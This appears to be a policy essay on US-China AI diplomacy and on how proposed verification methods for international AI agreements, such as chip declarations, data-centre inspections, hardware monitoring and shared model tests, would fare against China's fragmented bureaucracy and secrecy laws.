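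Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague, wanted to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and by working out what human control means in practice. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses were unacceptable. Reaching that agreement would take military engineers as well as diplomats.

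Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incident reports and testing methods if they were reciprocal, but said China would not accept a role in a system of risk assessment or compliance that the United States had designed alone. Cai also warned against treating civilian AI and open-source models as security threats. That condition would be awkward for Americans who worry mainly that anyone can download a dangerous model.

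The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign researchers generally link to the Ministry of State Security, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance of AI. Its closeness to the security services makes this mildly encouraging, but supporting leadership by the two countries is a much smaller step than being willing to tell the CIA about accidents at Chinese laboratories.

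These experts blamed rivalry and mistrust for the lack of progress, and none of them blamed China's divided bureaucracy. They may be right, but a scholar in Beijing has little to gain from complaining in public that the ministries can't agree.

American arguments for the dialogue may add to the mistrust. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to win support for the talks in Washington, but China's Ministry of State Security can also read the argument.

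### Washington's own divisions

The United States has changed its negotiators more than China has. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024, and the Treasury led it in 2026. The Treasury has no laboratory that tests frontier models. The government's main testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls that Beijing most resents. To exchange testing methods with China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would need help from Commerce, whose latest measure annoyed the Chinese officials he is trying to persuade.

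Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. After Shenzhen he played down the disagreement and said that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. A Chinese official might say much the same about Xi, and a foreigner would find that equally hard to check.

Trump's own instructions have not been very clear. The Straits Times reported that he agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent's promise to exchange testing methods and Kratsios's warning about global governance are compatible in principle, but an American official who suggested a common testing standard in a meeting could have trouble telling whether the president supported Bessent or Kratsios.

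News of an American incident could also fail to reach Beijing. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report most critical safety incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the Chinese state television account that his state could start building trust while Washington moved slowly. States can hold useful talks, but California could not promise that the US government would pass on a warning.

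### Which constraint has mattered more?

The timing of the talks follows politics more closely than changes in China's bureaucracy. China sent officials from six bodies to Geneva under Biden, and all six bodies still existed during the long gap that followed. Talks resumed after Trump and Xi decided to have them. This fits the view that trust and will matter more than divided authority, at least in getting officials to meet and leaders to make general statements.

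The United States seems to have limited what those statements could include more than China did. Beijing wanted wider international participation, and Washington refused it. At the Brookings event that China Daily covered, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, gave another reason for modest goals. He thought arms control was an unsuitable model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. More unity within the Chinese government would not fix either problem.

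But the agreements so far have required very little of Chinese agencies, so they can't show how well those agencies would carry out a demanding one. Putnam's two-table theory suggests that hard bargaining at home starts when a ministry has something to lose. The Ministry of State Security had no reason to oppose an hour of talks in New York, but it would have reason to oppose a rule that made it hand over details of a cyber incident within a day.

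Once the channel opens, fragmentation in China could therefore become a greater constraint on it than divisions in America. Foreign governments can also learn of American incidents from companies, journalists and victims, who often make them public. Washington would depend more on official Chinese reports, and so on every office those reports have to pass through.

Sheehan told the Brookings audience that a good result in November would be a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving, cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. If Trump and Xi endorse the channel again in Miami and Washington names its office, but Beijing still can't name one, divided authority will look like a much better explanation than it did at the first three summits of 2026.

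## Verification proposals tested against Chinese institutions

By early December 2026, neither Beijing nor Washington had announced any way of checking whether the other was keeping its promises about AI. Researchers have been designing such checks since 2023, mainly for limits on training. They have written much more about chips than about which Chinese officials would have to cooperate.

### Who checks whom

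Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguished domestic oversight, in which a government checks the companies on its own territory, from international oversight, in which governments check each other. If the Hangzhou company had to keep its training runs below an agreed limit, officials from the CAC or MIIT would carry out the domestic oversight, and foreign inspectors would carry out the international oversight.

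Beijing has far more power over a Chinese company than a foreign inspector would. The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in DigiChina's English translation, requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security officers collect data for an investigation. A foreign inspector sees only what Beijing agrees to show, and also has to consider that Beijing itself might be cheating.

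A foreign government could inspect the company directly, or it could check how well Beijing does its own inspections. China would probably find the second easier to accept, but any mistake or lie that Zhejiang sent to Beijing would then reach the foreign government too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under an agreement, but left open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement was working.

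### The main designs

In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model it is holding in memory. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that the saved copies match a declared run, partly by repeating pieces of it. Governments also track new chips from the factory so that nobody can build up an unlisted stock.

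With random sampling, inspectors would not need to check every chip. If an undeclared run used 5% of a country's chips, and inspecting any one of them would reveal it, a sample of 60 would catch the run about 95% of the time. For a run on 2,000 chips out of a million, the same chance of detection would require a sample of about 1,500. But inspectors can only sample chips on the list, so they would not find a cluster that Zhejiang had left off.

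*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose consent they need. A government can use satellites, customs records, financial intelligence, energy data and whistleblowers without the other government's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers do need that consent. Chips that report their own location or use need the cooperation of the companies that make them.

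A fuller design came from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

- Did the declared training run really produce this model?
- Does the model have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test?
- Does the declared work account for all the chips in known data centres?
- Are there hidden data centres?

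A careful cheat would look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so strong evidence on three of the four questions is little use if the evidence on the fourth is weak.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

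### Secrecy and data laws

Two Chinese laws affect nearly all of these methods. One is the State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in February 2024. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers economic, scientific and technological matters if leaking them could harm national security or interests. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lets many bodies decide what is secret. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels of classification, and city-level bodies can use the lower two. The Central Military Commission defines military secrets separately.

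Hangzhou might therefore classify a list of the chips in its data centres without asking Beijing first. Under the law, harmless facts can also become a state secret when combined, so a national inventory of chips might be secret even if each company's figures were not.

The Data Security Law adds another barrier by prohibiting anyone in mainland China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan and, in serious cases, lose its licence. The law doesn't settle whether inspectors under an AI agreement would count as law enforcement. It also provides for controls on sending "important data" abroad, and requires each region and department to draw up its own catalogue of such data.

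Lawyers and analysts read the 2024 revision of China's State Secrets Law differently. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, points out that the revision kept the law's broad definition of secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the changes were not meant to make business harder for foreign companies. Both can be right, since the old law already covered a great deal.

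Neither law would stop a determined leadership from giving information to inspectors. The body that classified something can declassify it early, and so can its superior. The Data Security Law lets the authorities handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined. The difficulty is with lower-level officials. An official in Zhejiang could face prosecution for wrongly releasing a chip count but risks much less for wrongly withholding it. Beijing could change this by publishing a short list of facts that officials must give to inspectors, such as chip counts and power readings, and naming the office that hands them over.

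### Six methods in China

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Who must act or consent in China | Law in the way | Where local or company interests could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and clusters | Usable now, with doubtful data | NDRC, MIIT, provinces and owners | State Secrets Law, on combined data | Cities and owners leave chips out |
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now for counting chips | MIIT or NDRC, the province and the owner; the Central Military Commission for military sites | State Secrets Law, on closed sites | Local officials warn the owner |
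| Technical evidence of chip use | Small pilots | Cloud companies, MIIT, CAC and state security | Both laws | The operator controls the building |
| Shared model tests | Tests exist; proof of which model is in use is weak | CAC, testing institutes and the developer; state security for cyber tests | Both laws | The developer submits a safer version |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now, with unknown results | The employer, secrecy officials and state security | State Secrets Law, on staff | Staff fear punishment or are loyal to the company |
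| Outside intelligence | In use for other purposes | Nobody | Secrecy law threatens sources | Owners disguise sites |

The "readiness" column is partly a judgement, because no two governments have tried any of these methods on each other's AI.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

A declaration is the list of chips, sites and owners that a government hands over at the start, and almost every later check depends on it. The NDRC and MIIT have each surveyed owners, so Beijing would first have to decide whose figures to declare and reconcile any differences.

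Outsiders could still learn a lot from a Chinese declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch could attribute another 1.12 million to China but not to particular companies. Beijing could presumably name many of those owners.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and ownership of random samples of chips from factory to scrapyard. Owners of smuggled chips would resist, because a foreign inspector's findings could help American prosecutors. For chips already in China, the checks might only work if Washington promised not to use the results to enforce its export controls. The US Commerce Department would have to agree to this, so the proposal needs American as well as Chinese consent.

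*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. MIIT's register begins at roughly 190 H100s, so Beijing would have to survey many universities and small companies that it has so far left alone.

Inspectors could then visit the site and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes matching each chip's unique identifier to the list and comparing the site's power use with what those chips should draw. If the site used much more power than that, the owner might have left some chips off the list. Wasil and colleagues point to New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

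China would need one office to receive inspectors. MIIT already runs the office that escorts chemical weapons inspectors, so it has some relevant experience. But MIIT couldn't open a military data centre, and the State Secrets Law bars anyone from opening other closed sites without approval. The draft treaty tries to reduce this problem by letting sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring and less on visits. If a local official warned a company of a visit, the company couldn't easily remove thousands of chips overnight, but it could stop a forbidden training run.

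### Evidence from chips and models

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, so researchers want to monitor them. Features built into a chip could reveal the most, but each side would have to trust the chip's designer. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Americans would presumably be just as suspicious of a monitoring feature designed by Huawei.

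Separate devices avoid part of this problem because the two sides could design them together and fit some versions to existing chips. A network tap would record a sample of the data passing between chips. A power sensor could show that the chips had worked harder than the declared task required. But a monitoring device could also hide spying tools. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs, physical scans of the devices, and a fixed limit on how much information leaves the building.

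TC260 could write a standard for such devices, and MIIT's laboratories could examine them. The Ministry of State Security would probably make the final decision. Cloud companies would also have to let someone install the devices, and the most precise version might need one for every chip.

Engineers are still at an early stage in building verification systems. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s that would repeat declared work to check whether the results match. Amodo builds these systems, so it has an interest in promoting them. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster, but the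 design is only schematic. Existing security features are still much too weak to resist a state with physical access to the chips, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap is narrowing.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if neither side trusts the monitoring, states might have to reveal everything their chips are running or switch them off while a rival's inspectors watch. Switching them off is easy to check but very expensive, and a city that had subsidised a data centre would probably ask Beijing for an exemption.

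Shared model tests would reveal less about a company's hardware. Each side could run agreed tests on the other's models inside a secure facility. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the country under inspection controls what information leaves. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could do China's part, but the developer would have to hand over its model and the CAC would probably have to approve. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in China, so the Americans might not know who had the authority to sign.

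A test also proves little if the developer uses a different model afterwards. Inspectors could check a public chatbot by comparing its answers with those of the tested model, but for a model used only in-house they would need evidence from the chips, which depends on the least mature verification technology. Models with published weights are easier to check.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers submit all the code for monitored training runs so that inspectors can look for forbidden new methods. Software could do much of the review to protect trade secrets. Even so, Beijing would have to let a foreign-designed system read the most valuable work of companies like DeepSeek, and it seems unlikely to agree to that early on.

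### Asking people and looking from outside

Engineers usually know what their company's chips are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of their employer's claims to inspectors, then giving them regular private meetings with those inspectors. An engineer who knew of an undeclared run could report it there without having to find a safe way to make contact.

In China, those meetings would be dangerous for staff. People in jobs that involve state secrets need permission to go abroad, and the State Secrets Law restricts their travel and employment for a period after they leave those jobs. The employer, the local secrecy office and state security could each decide that a question was off limits. Rewards would increase the danger, because the Chinese authorities could easily treat a foreign payment to an informant as payment for spying.

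Whistleblowing to Beijing is much more realistic. The Data Security Law gives anyone the right to report violations of it and requires officials to protect the person's identity. The campaign against CFC-11 also used paid informants. The CAC could offer AI engineers a similar scheme, which would help it catch lying companies or city governments. The scheme would do little to help a foreign government that suspected Beijing itself.

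Other countries can gather intelligence on Chinese data centres without China's permission. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier found every site above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller sites. A cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might still escape notice if its owner tries to hide it.

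How much this matters depends on the compute limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, sets its ban at 10²⁷. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s could pass the lower limit in about a month, but even 10,000 would take about eight years to reach the higher one. Satellites could therefore help enforce the higher limit, but they could easily miss a site capable of breaking the lower one.

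Other outside evidence has similar gaps. Economists have used energy data to question China's growth figures, as Wasil and colleagues note, but a power bill doesn't show whether the electricity went to training a model or serving customers. Customs records will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. Washington may also be unable to share evidence from spies without exposing the source.

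*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) concludes that AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided governments prepare. It recommends that governments build an incomplete system early, so that they can close the gaps quickly if they later decide to. For China, a sensible first step might be a few visits to ordinary commercial data centres, hosted by MIIT, with no access to models.

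### A treaty meets the party-state

*A Narrow Path* proposes a 20-year ban on the most powerful AI models and licences for somewhat less powerful ones. A 2025 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum tested the plan against China's political economy and identified four assumptions that might fail.

The plan assumes that each country will have an AI regulator independent of politicians, with the power to stop training runs and even dissolve companies. China has no tradition of such independence. In a scenario from the analysis, a regulator makes small concessions to a developer and its local allies until the rules mean little.

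It also assumes that officials throughout the country will enforce the rules. According to the analysis, some cities would likely shield their developers instead, much as they once shielded polluters.

Companies are also supposed to police themselves through review boards and compliance staff, but in a competitive Chinese company those people may have little power to object. A developer could record each project as under the limit and still end up with a model well above it.

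The last assumption is that China's leaders will keep wanting the agreement. They might comply while they need foreign chips and markets, then drop out once China can make enough advanced chips itself. The author expects political problems like this, rather than bureaucratic ones, to be the biggest obstacle to an ambitious treaty.

Some of the evidence is less convincing than the general argument. The analysis cites the cancelled listing of Ant Group as a sign that regulators lack independence, but in that case Beijing also stopped a powerful company, as a treaty would require. The analysis also suggests that Chinese developers would take more risks with the rules than foreign ones, but it doesn't compare how the two have behaved. Its scenarios are hypothetical, so they can show how a treaty might fail but not how often it would.

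*Fragmented Authority in China and the Prospects for AI Safety Agreements* proposes more modest remedies than *A Narrow Path* does. China's nuclear power regulators are not independent of the Party, but they work with international inspectors and have a good reputation for competence. An AI treaty could aim for similar regulators. It could describe foreign training and equipment for local offices as technical assistance, and this assistance would also give outsiders a better view of what those offices do. The Party committees inside companies might help enforce the rules, though they could just as well enforce secrecy. The paper also suggests that the United States and its AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

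### An invented discrepancy

Suppose inspectors find that a Chinese data centre used more power than its declared work required. They want to know whether Beijing ordered or approved a secret training run. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before the visit, the inspectors put the chance that Beijing is deliberately cheating at 10%. If it is cheating, they will find a discrepancy 90% of the time. If Beijing is honest but its records are poor, they will still find one 40% of the time, because an owner filled in a form badly or a city hid some chips from everyone, including Beijing. If Beijing is honest and its records are good, that falls to 5%.

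Out of 1,000 such cases, Beijing would be cheating in 100:

| | Poor records | Good records |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is cheating and inspectors find a discrepancy | 90 | 90 |
| Beijing is honest and inspectors find a discrepancy | 360 | 45 |
| Chance that a discrepancy means Beijing is cheating | 90 in 450, or 20% | 90 in 135, or 67% |

The same inspection finding can mean different things depending on how good the records are. Good records would give inspectors strong grounds for demanding an explanation. If the records were poor and Beijing blamed the province, it would probably be telling the truth.

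Divided authority makes violations more likely, and it also makes deliberate ones harder to prove, because Beijing can plausibly blame any company or local government that might have acted alone.

Poor records also help a government that plans to cheat. If Washington would only retaliate when it was at least 50% sure of cheating, a single discrepancy in poor records would never be enough to trigger retaliation. An honest government would benefit from better records, because poor ones would expose it to false suspicion in 360 cases out of 900 instead of 45. A foreign partner might therefore learn something about Beijing's intentions from whether it is willing to fix its records before the agreement starts.

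A second check helps if it is independent. If it had the same error rates and also found a discrepancy, the chance of cheating would rise from 20% to 36% with poor records, and from 67% to 97% with good ones. But two Chinese registers that both copied the owner's form would share the owner's mistakes, so they would count as one check.

### Would a divided China leak more?

Having so many agencies and companies involved could also make secrets harder to keep. A hidden training run would need engineers, a data centre, electricity and probably someone in the local government. If 200 people knew and each had a 1% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the rest, there would be about an 87% chance of the secret getting out.

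The CFC-11 case gives this argument some support, since people at the firms talked freely to undercover buyers. Rival agencies may also expose each other. MIIT, for example, might willingly tell the leadership that another ministry's project had broken the rules.

But much of that information would stay inside the party-state. An agency that wants to embarrass a rival can complain to Cai Qi or a vice-premier without involving foreigners. The 200 people also don't act independently, because they face the same secrecy law and may have watched the same colleague get punished. Baker and colleagues accept that whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A well-run secret project would involve few people and choose them carefully.

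People who do talk may not know the most important fact, which is whether the company acted alone or on orders from Beijing. An engineer in Hangzhou could reveal that the company had trained a forbidden model, and an electricity official could confirm that the data centre had been running at full power, without either knowing who had made the decision. More sources would therefore help foreigners discover a violation, but would help them much less in deciding who was responsible.
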